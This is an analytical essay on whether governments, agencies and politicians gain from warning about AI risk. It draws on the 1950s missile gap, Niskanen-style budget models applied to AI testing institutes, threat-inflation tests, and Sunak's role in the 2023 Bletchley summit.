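# What Governments Gain from Warning about AI Risk: Agencies, Budgets and Political Careers

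## The claim that governments gain from AI warnings, and how to test it

Governments have begun to warn citizens about artificial intelligence. Britain founded a public institute in 2023 to test the most capable AI systems for dangers, and the US Commerce Department set up a smaller counterpart. Officials describe harms ranging from cyberattacks with AI tools to systems that people can no longer control. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited the institute in support of his warning to a committee of MPs that the technology could soon do significant harm. Some critics respond to such warnings by asking who benefits from them.

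The strongest version of the claim is that agencies, politicians and intelligence services all have a material interest in the public seeing AI as dangerous, so the public should discount what they say about it. On this account, an agency that studies a danger depends on a sponsor (the treasury, legislature or president that decides its budget), and the sponsor funds it because it believes in the danger. Economists since William Niskanen have modelled agency heads as people who want the largest budget the sponsor will grant. Politicians can win votes, office or a later career by taking up a neglected issue, and political scientists call those who do so political entrepreneurs. Intelligence services gain when a topic becomes a security matter that justifies secrecy and special powers, a process scholars call securitisation.

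Governments can gain from AI warnings without anyone lying. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has made this argument about American defence policy, and much of it applies to AI. Learning about a security threat is expensive, so most of what the public hears comes from government or from analysts with ties to it. Each taxpayer pays only a little towards the response, while the benefits go to a few groups with strong reasons to organise. New leaders grow up hearing the warnings and repeat them, sometimes because it seems politically safe and sometimes because they believe them. AI testing fits this pattern rather well, because few outsiders can rerun a test on an unreleased model.

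The argument is older than the worry about AI. Brito and Watkins made it about cyberattacks in 2011, and a reply on the blog of Princeton's CITP, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, argued that their conclusions were wrong. Rosenberg's *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025) describes a long tradition of fear appeals in both American parties, with China and climate change as examples. Politicians can gain from fear of climate change even though the planet is warming.

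The claim conflates three ideas: that someone benefits from a warning, that they give it because they benefit, and that the warning is exaggerated. Critics can usually document the benefit, but the motive and the exaggeration need separate evidence.

### The missile gap

An American false alarm shows how much the three can differ. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and it soon launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were building such missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

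The official estimates appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file built around a 1968 internal review. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 operational launchers. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the true number was four.

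The claim of a missile gap was a gross exaggeration, and people gained from it. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, credits Kennedy's election victory largely to the issue, and adds that within months of taking office Kennedy won extra appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, kept giving the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

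But the CIA's estimators were also badly wrong, and there is little sign of greed in their reasoning. In February 1961, Sherman Kent dictated a briefing note for the agency's director, saying that the evidence on Soviet deployment was so poor that the estimators "would prefer to pass over it completely". They gave numbers because the weapon mattered too much to leave out and because defence planners needed figures. They had no photographs of most of the country, so they reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not show a lack of missile sites. The 1968 review should be read with some caution because the agency was reviewing its own work. Kent's note is better evidence because he dictated it months before the agencies discovered their mistake.

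The CIA also gained work it apparently did not want. Gene Poteat, a retired CIA officer, told the story at a panel published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. When President Eisenhower ordered the agency to build spy planes and satellites to see what the Soviets had, its director, Allen Dulles, protested that "we're not in that business". Eisenhower replied that Dulles was in it now. This is an anecdote told half a century later, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, fear of Soviet arms gave the agency a large new field of work, and the pictures later helped to lower the missile estimates.

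Kennedy plainly wanted to win, but he did not exaggerate on every point. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, finds that although Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend in missile numbers, on other points he could gain just by stating the facts accurately, because they were shocking enough.

That leaves the Air Force, which seems to have had the benefit and the motive, and to have exaggerated. The journalist Fred Kaplan, on the same panel as Poteat, said flatly that it had a vested interest in high numbers, since they justified its budget. Thielmann agrees about the benefit but thinks it difficult to reach firm conclusions about motives. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, blamed the myth on people in the Pentagon who were "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic". It is also unclear whether Kennedy acted in good faith.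 Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles in July 1960, and in October Kennedy was still telling television viewers that the Soviets would be ahead. Yet Day points out that definitive satellite evidence came only in late 1961, so until then Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

If historians cannot settle what these people wanted even with the declassified files, nobody will settle what officials who spoke in 2026 wanted, but the officials' conduct is easier to check.

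### What a motive does to a warning

People with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. Air Force officers could have wanted more bombers and also counted Soviet missiles correctly. Their motive affects only how much weight their word deserves, and we can estimate that effect with simple arithmetic.

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener thinks a danger is 20 per cent likely. A body with nothing at stake would warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. That is a ratio of nine, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 69 per cent. A body whose budget depends on the danger would warn 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of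 the time if it were not. That ratio is about 1.6, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 28 per cent.

A discounted warning should still raise the listener's estimate of the risk, though people sometimes wrongly treat it as a reassurance. If the body with the budget at stake stayed quiet, the listener should lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 3, because its silence would be so unexpected. The discount applies only to the speaker's word, so satellite photographs could settle the missile question regardless of who paid for them.

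### Risk framing and threat inflation

*Risk framing* means presenting AI to the public or to funders mainly as a danger to be managed, rather than as a source of growth or national advantage. Such framing can be accurate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts: one by a research institute that expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, and one by a group concerned with present harms such as bias. They argue that visions of this kind shape agendas, funding priorities and regulation. The paper is good evidence that framings differ, but rather thin evidence that any of them brings in money, because it relies on a close reading of one text per camp and does not track funding.

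*Threat inflation* means stating a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. The best-known definition, in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection edited by Thrall and Cramer, instead describes an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". The word "attempt" makes motive part of that definition. The definition used here leaves motive out, so it also covers people who inflate a threat by honest mistake, as the CIA's estimators did. Thrall and Cramer's collection includes explanations from psychology as well as domestic politics, so self-interest has never been the only proposed cause.

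How does anyone tell inflation from prudence? Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the case for invading Iraq, lists four signs:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case assertions across a range of questions that have little to do with each other;
- a double standard that favors alarming intelligence;
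- circular logic, as when officials took Saddam Hussein's hostility as proof of his weapons and the weapons as proof of his hostility.

The Cato Institute adds a subtler form, in which the speaker names a real possibility and leaves out how unlikely it is. Its example is someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches in the Rockies. Belief in the missile gap grew partly in this way. Thielmann writes that until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, and listeners took them as forecasts of what the Soviets would build. The Cato Institute concedes that the line is hardest to draw when the speaker's job is to warn, as it is for an AI testing institute.

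### Four tests

| Test | Question | Counts for the theory | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Did money or authority follow the warning? | The budget or powers grew soon afterwards | Nothing changed, or the growth came first |
| Choice | Did the speaker pick the framing that paid over others on offer? | The framing moved with the sponsor's taste while the findings stayed put | The speaker kept a framing that the sponsor disliked |
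| Evidence | Did the warning exceed what people knew at the time? | Bare worst cases; experts with the same facts said less | The speaker gave the uncertainty and corrected errors |
| Cost | Did the warning continue when it cost something? | It stopped or softened | It went on despite lost money, allies or office |

The easiest test is whether governments gained, but it is also the least informative, because real dangers bring in budgets too. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that Washington started or sped up after the Soviet successes of 1957. Inflated estimates may have contributed, but so did a real satellite that anyone could track. Finding no gain weakens the theory more than finding one supports it. But the speaker may still have been seeking a gain, since the Cato Institute observes that alarmism rarely works, and someone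 may well try it and get nothing.

The choice test is whether officials selected one argument from several, which is more direct evidence of motive. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, described such a selection in 2003 when he said that weapons of mass destruction were "the one issue that everyone could agree on" as a reason for invading Iraq.

Hindsight can distort the evidence test. Bird and Bird call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and a warning about AI should likewise be judged by what its author could have known at the time. The cost test is the best guide to sincerity, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

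### Other explanations

In every case, at least three other explanations compete with self-interest. The simplest is that the danger is real and growing. In the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Prime Minister Burnham says that Britain had more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though he is citing this figure to support his own warning. If this explanation is right, warnings should rise and fall with incidents, and people with nothing to gain should also be giving them.

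Or someone may have demanded action. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and that the government declined. He was therefore under pressure before his November warning and had already rejected one popular proposal.

The remaining rival explanation is that AI companies wanted the warnings. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of politics "Bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor while the bars were shut. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to state regulation, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI firms as the bootleggers.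 Safety rules carry compliance costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up may not. R Street argues that the leading firms have reason to want such rules because five or six companies keep swapping the lead, others follow close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Lawmakers who don't understand the technology rely on the firms' experts to write the rules, and the advocates' moral case makes the result look respectable. R Street grants that many advocates are sincere.

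The account explains why a firm might want regulation, but R Street names no AI rule that a firm obtained in this way. The account also describes companies using agencies for profit, so evidence of corporate lobbying would weaken the claim that agencies warn for their own benefit.

The Baptists also don't always want what the bootleggers want. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders in September asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits. Partners in Yandle's coalitions don't have to like each other, and big firms might still bear such rules more easily than small ones. But the letter accuses the companies of breaking the public's trust, so it seems poorly suited to giving them political cover.

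### Bodies and events, 2023 to 2026

- **November 2023:** Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain launches its AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States announces its own.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
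- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the US centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **September 2025:** California's governor signs a narrower bill by Wiener.
- **July 2026:** Andy Burnham becomes prime minister.
- **By November 2026:** The US centre has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- **29 November 2026:** AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warn that AI could outpace human control.
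- **30 November 2026:** Burnham cites the letter before the Commons Liaison Committee, and his office publishes it.
- **The same day:** He announces a government committee on AI, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.
- **4 December 2026:** The date set for King Charles III to host a session on AI principles.

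## Why an agency might want a bigger threat: the budget model and its rivals

In one economic model, an agency gets more money when its sponsor comes to value its work more. Niskanen published the model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) while he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Pentagon, and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He meant it to cover public bodies in general but often used the Department of Defense as an example.

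Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get. They might care about salary, power, reputation, patronage or the chance to change things, and he argued that all of these grow with the budget. He thought the assumption would work even for officials who care little about money and a lot about the public interest, presumably because they also need funds to do what they think is right. So even if the model fitted an AI institute perfectly, that wouldn't show that anyone there was selfish.

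He also assumed that a bureau offers a year's work for a year's budget and that its sponsor can only accept or refuse, whereas a shop's customers pay per item and decide how many to buy. The bureau can therefore ask for the most that the sponsor would pay rather than go without. This works only if the sponsor can't buy the service elsewhere and doesn't know what it costs to provide.

### The model in numbers

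Imagine a body that tests AI models. Let Q be the number of tests it does in a year, and count money in thousands of pounds. All the figures are invented. The sponsor will pay up to

B = aQ − bQ²

for Q tests, and the least that the tests can cost is

C = cQ + dQ².

Here a is roughly what the first test is worth to the sponsor, and b sets how fast the value of further tests falls. The first test costs roughly c, and d sets how fast the cost of further tests rises as the body hires scarcer people. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) restates the 1971 book's model in this notation. The 1968 article has b/2 where the book has b, which makes no difference to the argument.

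If a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, one more test is worth 100 − 2Q and costs 20 + 2Q. The public does best when these are equal, so the efficient number of tests is 20. Those tests are worth 1,600 and cost 800, for a net public gain of 800.

The bureau instead wants the largest B. B peaks at a/2b, or 50 tests, for which the sponsor would pay 2,500. But 50 tests cost at least 3,500, so the bureau picks the largest output its budget can cover, which is (a − c)/(b + d), or 40 tests. The sponsor pays 2,400, which is what the tests cost. An auditor would find no waste, because every pound goes on testing, yet the sponsor would be just as well off with no bureau. At 40 tests, another test costs 100 and is worth 20.

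Waste appears when output is cheaper to expand. If d falls to 0.25, the bureau can afford 50 tests, the number at which B peaks. It collects 2,500 for work that needs only 1,625, leaving 875 to spare. Niskanen warned that an analyst looking for this spare money should expect no help from the bureau, which has no reason to reveal its minimum costs or even to find out what they are.

### What fear does to the sponsor's offer

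Now suppose that a warning frightens the sponsor, so that a rises from 100 to 120 while the other figures stay the same. The bureau's output rises from 40 tests to 50, and its budget from 2,400 to 3,500. A 20 per cent increase in the value the sponsor places on the first test therefore raises the budget by 46 per cent.

Niskanen did not write about frightened sponsors here, so treating a threat as a rise in *a* extends his model, though only slightly. He wrote that a bureau "will often find it rewarding to try to shift its demand function", and he expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion, with the support of whoever sells the bureau its specialised labour and equipment. A security warning is one way to promote a testing body, and the firms that rent computers to it might well support the warning.

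He came closest to discussing threats in a remark about b, where he suggested that a bureau could gain by citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the sponsor must meet whatever the cost. In the model, such a sponsor values the first few tests very highly, but the value of each further test falls quickly. If a rises to 180 and b to 3, for example, the efficient number of tests stays at 20. The bureau now does 30 tests instead of 40, and it receives 2,700 instead of 2,400 for work that needs only 1,500. A warning that persuades ministers they must have some testing at any price could therefore lead them to spend more money on fewer tests.

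The model leaves open whether the warning is true. If ministers have learned of a real danger, the efficient number of tests in the simple example rises from 20 to 25, and they should pay for more testing. But a bureau that exaggerates gets the same increase as one that reports accurately, at least until the sponsor finds out.

### Officials who want spare money, not big budgets

Most of a bureau's budget pays for the work it promised, and its officials may get little pleasure from that part. In 1974 two Quebec economists, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, replaced the total budget in the model with the discretionary budget, which is what an agency has left after paying the minimum cost of its work. Miller and Moe report that Niskanen himself published a revised model in 1975 in which officials have more complicated goals.

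In the example, a bureau that maximises B − C does 20 tests, the efficient number, but it charges the sponsor the full 1,600 that those tests are worth, spends 800 on them and keeps the other 800. The public therefore gets the right amount of testing at twice the necessary price. If the sponsor becomes more frightened and a rises to 120, the bureau does 25 tests, its budget rises to 2,375, and the spare money grows from 800 to 1,250.

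An outsider would have trouble spotting this kind of bureau. Spare money at an AI-testing body might pay for idle staff, but it might also pay for research that turns out to matter and that the treasury would never have approved. A bureau that follows the original model is easier to spot, because it does a lot of testing that nobody much needs.

### Sponsors who bargain back

Miller and Moe kept Niskanen's assumption that officials want bigger budgets but changed his account of the sponsor. In Niskanen's model, the sponsor reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose. Miller and Moe found this odd because the sponsor doesn't try to get a good deal for itself, and because real legislatures make the final decision on budgets.

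Niskanen argued that legislators decide budgets through committees, and that the members who join a committee tend to be the ones who want more of what its bureaus produce. The committee then puts one proposal to the whole legislature, which must vote yes or no. Miller and Moe replied that the literature on budgeting describes appropriations committees as frugal, and that if committees do cause the overspending, the legislature that set them up deserves much of the blame. They thought the real case closest to Niskanen's model was one studied by Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in which a local school board puts a tax proposal to the voters. A large electorate can do little except accept or reject the figure, while a finance ministry is much less passive.

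In their version the sponsor pays a flat price per test, and the result depends on which side announces its terms first. If the sponsor first announces how many tests it would buy at each price, the bureau quotes the price that brings in the most money. With the original figures, it quotes 50 per test, the sponsor buys 25 tests, and the budget is 1,250, a little over half of what Niskanen's bureau gets.

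The sponsor can also make the bureau quote first, saying how many tests it would deliver at each possible price without knowing which price the sponsor will pick. At any price, the bureau's budget is largest if it promises as many tests as that price will cover. Its quotes therefore reveal its true costs, even though it is free to lie. The sponsor uses the quotes to order the efficient 20 tests and pays 800. Miller and Moe conceded that these conditions are unrealistic, but pointed out that economists' model of perfect competition is too.

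The table applies the same scare to all four versions. The last column shows how much worse off the sponsor is than before the scare, assuming that the alarm was false and the true value of the tests stayed at its level when a was 100.

| Version | Tests, before and after | Budget, before and after | Rise in budget | Sponsor's loss if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and wants the biggest budget | 40 → 50 | 2,400 → 3,500 | 46% | 1,000 |
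| Bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and wants the most spare money | 20 → 25 | 1,600 → 2,375 | 48% | 500 |
| Sponsor reveals its demand and pays per test | 25 → 30 | 1,250 → 1,800 | 44% | 325 |
| Sponsor hides its demand and pays per test | 20 → 25 | 800 → 1,125 | 41% | 50 |

The budget grows by 41 to 48 per cent in every row, including the bottom one, where the sponsor has all the bargaining power and the bureau wastes nothing. So a rise in an institute's budget after a warning does not show that the institute exploited anybody. The versions differ much more in the sponsor's loss from a false alarm, which is twenty times as large in the top row as in the bottom row.

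Even the sponsor in the bottom row pays more when it is afraid, so careful bargaining saves the government money but still leaves the bureau a reason to sound alarmed. It must also be hard for a government to hide how much it is willing to pay when its prime minister has just publicly called AI an urgent danger, and this weakens its position in budget talks.

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, accepted that officials maximise budgets but still found Niskanen's prediction of oversized bureaus fragile. Niskanen's bureau in effect charges the sponsor the most it would pay for each unit of output. If the bureau cannot do so, it may produce less than a private industry would. Conybeare added that competition, a dependence on specialised resources, and output that benefits people whether or not they pay for it would all pull an oversized bureau back towards the normal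 level. The last two seem to describe AI testing fairly well, since it needs scarce staff and a warning about a dangerous model protects everybody.

It is harder to judge how much competition AISI faces. Niskanen wanted governments to create rival bureaus and let legislatures move work between them, and no second AISI competes for the same British money. But ministers can also hear about AI dangers from companies, academics and foreign institutes. They therefore depend on AISI less than American presidents in the 1950s depended on the Air Force and the CIA for estimates of Soviet missile numbers, except where the evidence requires access to unreleased models.

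### Officials who prefer small, influential units

Everyone in a bureau benefits from a bigger budget, including people who did nothing to win it. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, used this point to argue against treating a bureau as a single person with a single goal. A senior official who spends months fighting the treasury for a bigger budget puts in all of that effort herself but gets only a small share of the benefit. She would do better to spend the time improving her own job.

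Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist at the London School of Economics, set out to refute the economists' account of bureaucracy and ended up writing a rival economic model, which he called bureau-shaping and developed in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Senior officials have the most influence over a bureau's policy, so their preferences count most. In his account, they would rather do interesting work in a small, elite unit close to political power than run a large organisation with many staff and many things that can go wrong. They will often hand routine work to contractors or separate agencies, as British departments did under a reform programme called Next Steps.

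On Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory, an official could talk up a danger without wanting a bigger budget. A frightened government might invite her to meetings, show her secret material and ask for her advice, which are the rewards a bureau-shaper values. A flat budget would therefore not show that an AI institute's warnings were free of self-interest. When Burnham cited the AISI directors' letter before MPs, he gave the directors public attention, which Dunleavy's officials would have valued much more than a larger payroll.

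If a growing budget counts as budget-maximising and a flat one counts as bureau-shaping, no budget figure could count against the claim that officials are acting in their own interest. Bureau-shaping needs its own test, and the natural one is to look at which work an agency keeps and which it gives away. An agency that fought to keep dull, large-scale inspection work would be evidence against Dunleavy's model.

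### Officials who guard a reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied American government departments between 1862 and 1928 in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He argued that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won freedom to make policy because many outside groups came to believe that these departments could do things no one else could. Niskanen treats reputation as one of the benefits that grow with an agency's budget. In Carpenter's account, an agency first earns a reputation through its work, and that reputation then brings autonomy and perhaps, later, money.

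An agency that depends on its reputation has a reason not to exaggerate, because it will need people to believe its next warning. But this restrains the agency only if someone eventually finds out that it exaggerated. If it warns of a disaster that never comes, it can always say that the warning prevented the disaster.

Reputation can also push an agency to overstate a threat. The public would blame a testing body that approved a model that soon did serious harm, but would probably forget one that worried too much about a harmless model. The head of such a body might then warn a little too often for fear of blame. That would still be threat inflation by the definition used here, but the budget model would not explain it, because the motive would not be money.

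### Do officials really maximise budgets?

Niskanen suggested testing his model by comparing bureaus with private firms that do the same work, such as public and private hospitals, or the Social Security Administration and insurance companies. He admitted that the test would be difficult to apply to a sole producer like the Department of Defense. It would be difficult to apply to national AI-testing bodies for much the same reason.

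He tried a different test in 1975, which Conybeare describes. He used American appropriations over time to check whether bureaus got more money after a merger than they would have got separately. Some did, and he took this as a sign that size gives a bureau bargaining power. Conybeare preferred a test that follows more directly from the model. No budget-maximising bureau would expand past the peak of B, because beyond that point more output means less money. The elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the sponsor buys more when the price falls by 1 per cent, shows which side of the peak a bureau is on. The bureau has not yet reached the peak if the elasticity is above one, and has passed it if the elasticity is below one.

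Conybeare cites a 1981 survey by McGuire that collected 19 such estimates from three studies. Only 6 were above one, so most of the bureaus were apparently producing more than the amount that would have brought them the largest budget. This counts against the theory, and Conybeare concluded that the evidence as a whole gave it little support. He suspected that bureaus had less bargaining power than Niskanen thought. But most of the estimates came from state and local government, and McGuire thought that local sponsors may know more about their bureaus and be more involved in budgets than federal sponsors. An AI-testing body works for a national government on a subject that few legislators understand, so the survey is weaker evidence about it than about local bureaus.

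Blais and Dion (1991) edited a volume on the question, *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*. Its chapters cover quantitative studies of budget outcomes, the voting habits and policy attitudes of public employees, public sector unions and government expenditure, and how far the model applies outside America. Most of the available tests are indirect. For example, an official's vote gives some indication of whether she likes big government, but it is weak evidence of how much money she will request from the treasury.

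The survey evidence goes against Niskanen more plainly. *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat* (Dolan, 2002) compared the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the federal government's top career officials. The data came from surveys and interviews in 1996 and 1997 and covered 15 programmes. According to the trade magazine Government Executive (2002), 47 per cent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives. The executives favoured more spending on only two of the 15, the environment and foreign aid.

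The officials did not favor their own departments. Those at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to spend less than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all handled by their department, and thought extra money would be better spent on public schools. Dolan concluded that it may be time to revise the theory.

The finding is good evidence against the idea that senior officials automatically want more of everything their department does, but weaker evidence about how they behave at budget time. Officials may give a researcher modest answers and then ask Congress for much more. The finding also compares them with the public, and Dolan noted that Americans call their government wasteful but ask for more spending when a survey names particular programmes. Officials could therefore want less spending than the public does and still request as much as they think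 they can get. Dolan also thought the executives might know more about current spending and about what was politically possible.

Dolan's executives and McGuire's local bureaus were also mostly doing settled work in ordinary times. The AI institutes are new, which may matter. Conybeare notes that Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in 1967, expected the desire for bigger budgets to be strongest in a bureau's early years, when "climbers" who hope to rise with it are in charge. Niskanen expected new bureaus to watch their costs closely and those facing a rapid increase in demand to stop caring about costs. An AI institute in 2026 could fit either of Niskanen's descriptions.

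### What each model predicts for an AI-testing body

The evidence gives little reason to assume that the heads of an AI institute want the largest possible budget, but it leaves open whether they would use a scare to get spare money, influence or protection from blame. The models differ enough on those points that observers can tell them apart by looking at more than the budget. None of the works above is about AI, so the predictions below extend the models to a small body that tests AI systems for a national government. The column on names is the most speculative, partly because ministers may choose the name without asking the staff.

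| Model | Size | Growth after a warning | Secrecy | Preferred work | Choice of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-maximising | As large as the sponsor will pay for, with many tests of little value | Fast, in staff and money | Hides its costs and publicises dangers | Whatever the sponsor fears most, in bulk | Follows the sponsor's current worry |
| Discretionary budget | Does about the right amount of work, with money to spare | Fast, with much of the rise left unspent on testing | Guards its cost figures closely | Work that looks expensive and is cheap to do | Follows the sponsor's worry, if that protects the spare money |
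| Sponsor that hides its demand | Close to what the work justifies | Grows, but from a lower base | Gains nothing by hiding its costs | What the sponsor orders | The sponsor decides |
| Bureau-shaping | Small, senior and well connected | Little new money, but more access to ministers | Advises in private and likes privileged information | Research and policy advice, with routine testing passed to others | Suggests strategy or security, not inspection |
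| Reputation | No larger than it can manage without embarrassment | Slow, and after visible successes more than after warnings | Publishes methods that experts can check, but is shy about failures | Difficult technical work that no one else can do | Keeps the name that outsiders already trust |

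## Rishi Sunak and the 2023 Bletchley summit

The budget models describe agencies, but Britain's work on AI risk began with a politician. The Cabinet Office considers Rishi Sunak the "main driving force" behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his later job at Microsoft. ACOBA, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, was the watchdog that advised former ministers on outside work. In the budget models, Sunak was the sponsor, who grants the budget. A prime minister does not need to warn of danger to get a budget, so any benefit he got from talking about AI risk must have been of another kind.

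### What political entrepreneurs invest, and why

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend not to form unless they offer members some separate benefit, because people can enjoy the results of a campaign without joining it. The people who might be harmed by an AI disaster are such a group, since they include nearly everyone.

Wagner (1966), in *Pressure groups and political entrepreneurs*, admired Olson's book but thought it neglected the institutions through which people deal with each other. People who never organise still vote, so a politician seeking their votes may offer them a law that no lobby has requested. In 1969 the political scientist Robert Salisbury looked at the people who start lobby groups. In his account, an organiser does the early work and members then pay for the benefits on offer, leaving the organiser with a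 profit such as a salary or influence.

John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda made the idea of the policy entrepreneur well known. In his definition, quoted in i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs*, these people invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a future return. They may be ministers, lobbyists or researchers. The return does not have to be selfish, since some mainly want to see their policy adopted.

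Kingdon also thought that problems, possible solutions and politics develop more or less independently, and that a "policy window" opens when all three line up. In the Commons Library's summary, a window opens with a new problem, a new government or a change in the national mood. It closes when the crisis passes, people decide that nothing will happen, or key people leave.

Neglected issues attract entrepreneurs because whoever acts first gets most of the credit and faces no organised opposition yet. A politician who promises to fix hospitals, by contrast, competes with most other politicians. American city managers were less likely to act as entrepreneurs where unions resisted changes to services, but opposition can also draw people in. When New York towns fought over fracking between 2008 and 2012, campaigns on one side led advocates on the other to join the fight.

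*Toward a Theory of the Political Entrepreneur* (Schneider and Teske, 1992) studied suburban governments and found that political entrepreneurs were especially likely to emerge where the budget had slack for them to reallocate. It also mattered how hard it was for residents to act together. Schneider and Teske's later book with Michael Mintrom used data from over 1,000 local governments and again explained entrepreneurs by costs and benefits. A summit is cheap by the standards of national government, so even a prime minister with little money to spare can afford one.

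But voters may have neglected an issue because they don't care much about it, so a political entrepreneur who takes it up should expect to gain less at the next election than in reputation and later career.

### From a growth plan to extinction risk

In March 2023 Sunak's government promised a "pro-innovation approach" to AI in a white paper. Ministers set out five broad principles, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them. They proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law.

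According to the meeting records in the Microsoft letter, Sunak had already met OpenAI on 13 February 2023 to discuss using AI in public services, and the company demonstrated a model that could handle more than text. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later. The white paper came out about six weeks after the demonstration, so seeing a powerful model did not by itself lead him to campaign on AI risk.

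By May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had left Google and begun to speak publicly about the dangers. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and his office said they had discussed risks including "existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak told the public that the government was looking at this very carefully.

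The Microsoft letter also lists a meeting with the same three companies on 24 April. But ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his job at Anthropic records only one meeting with that company, at the May roundtable, so the April date may be a mistake. Either way, he had met the companies before he announced the summit on 7 June.

On 12 June Sunak told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He was presenting safety as a national advantage, so it is hard to say that he simply switched from promoting growth to warning about risk.

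Sunak gave his fullest warning in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the extinction statement. He also said that people need not lose sleep over this now, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

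Two technology investors, Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth, did much of the work for Sunak. Clifford, who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, represented him in the summit preparations alongside a diplomat, Jonathan Black. Hogarth chaired the taskforce on advanced models that became AISI. He had warned about a race to build "God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023, before the government appointed him, so the job can't explain the warning.

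Clifford and Hogarth look more like Kingdon's entrepreneurs than Sunak does. They were outsiders who cared about the subject and had a solution ready, which was for the government to learn to test the models itself. Sunak provided the political backing. He had been in office for less than a year and was well behind in the polls, and no other leader had claimed the issue.

### What the summit produced

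The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. They recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks.

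A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models before and after release. This agreement was also voluntary. The participants also backed a scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. South Korea and France agreed to host further meetings.

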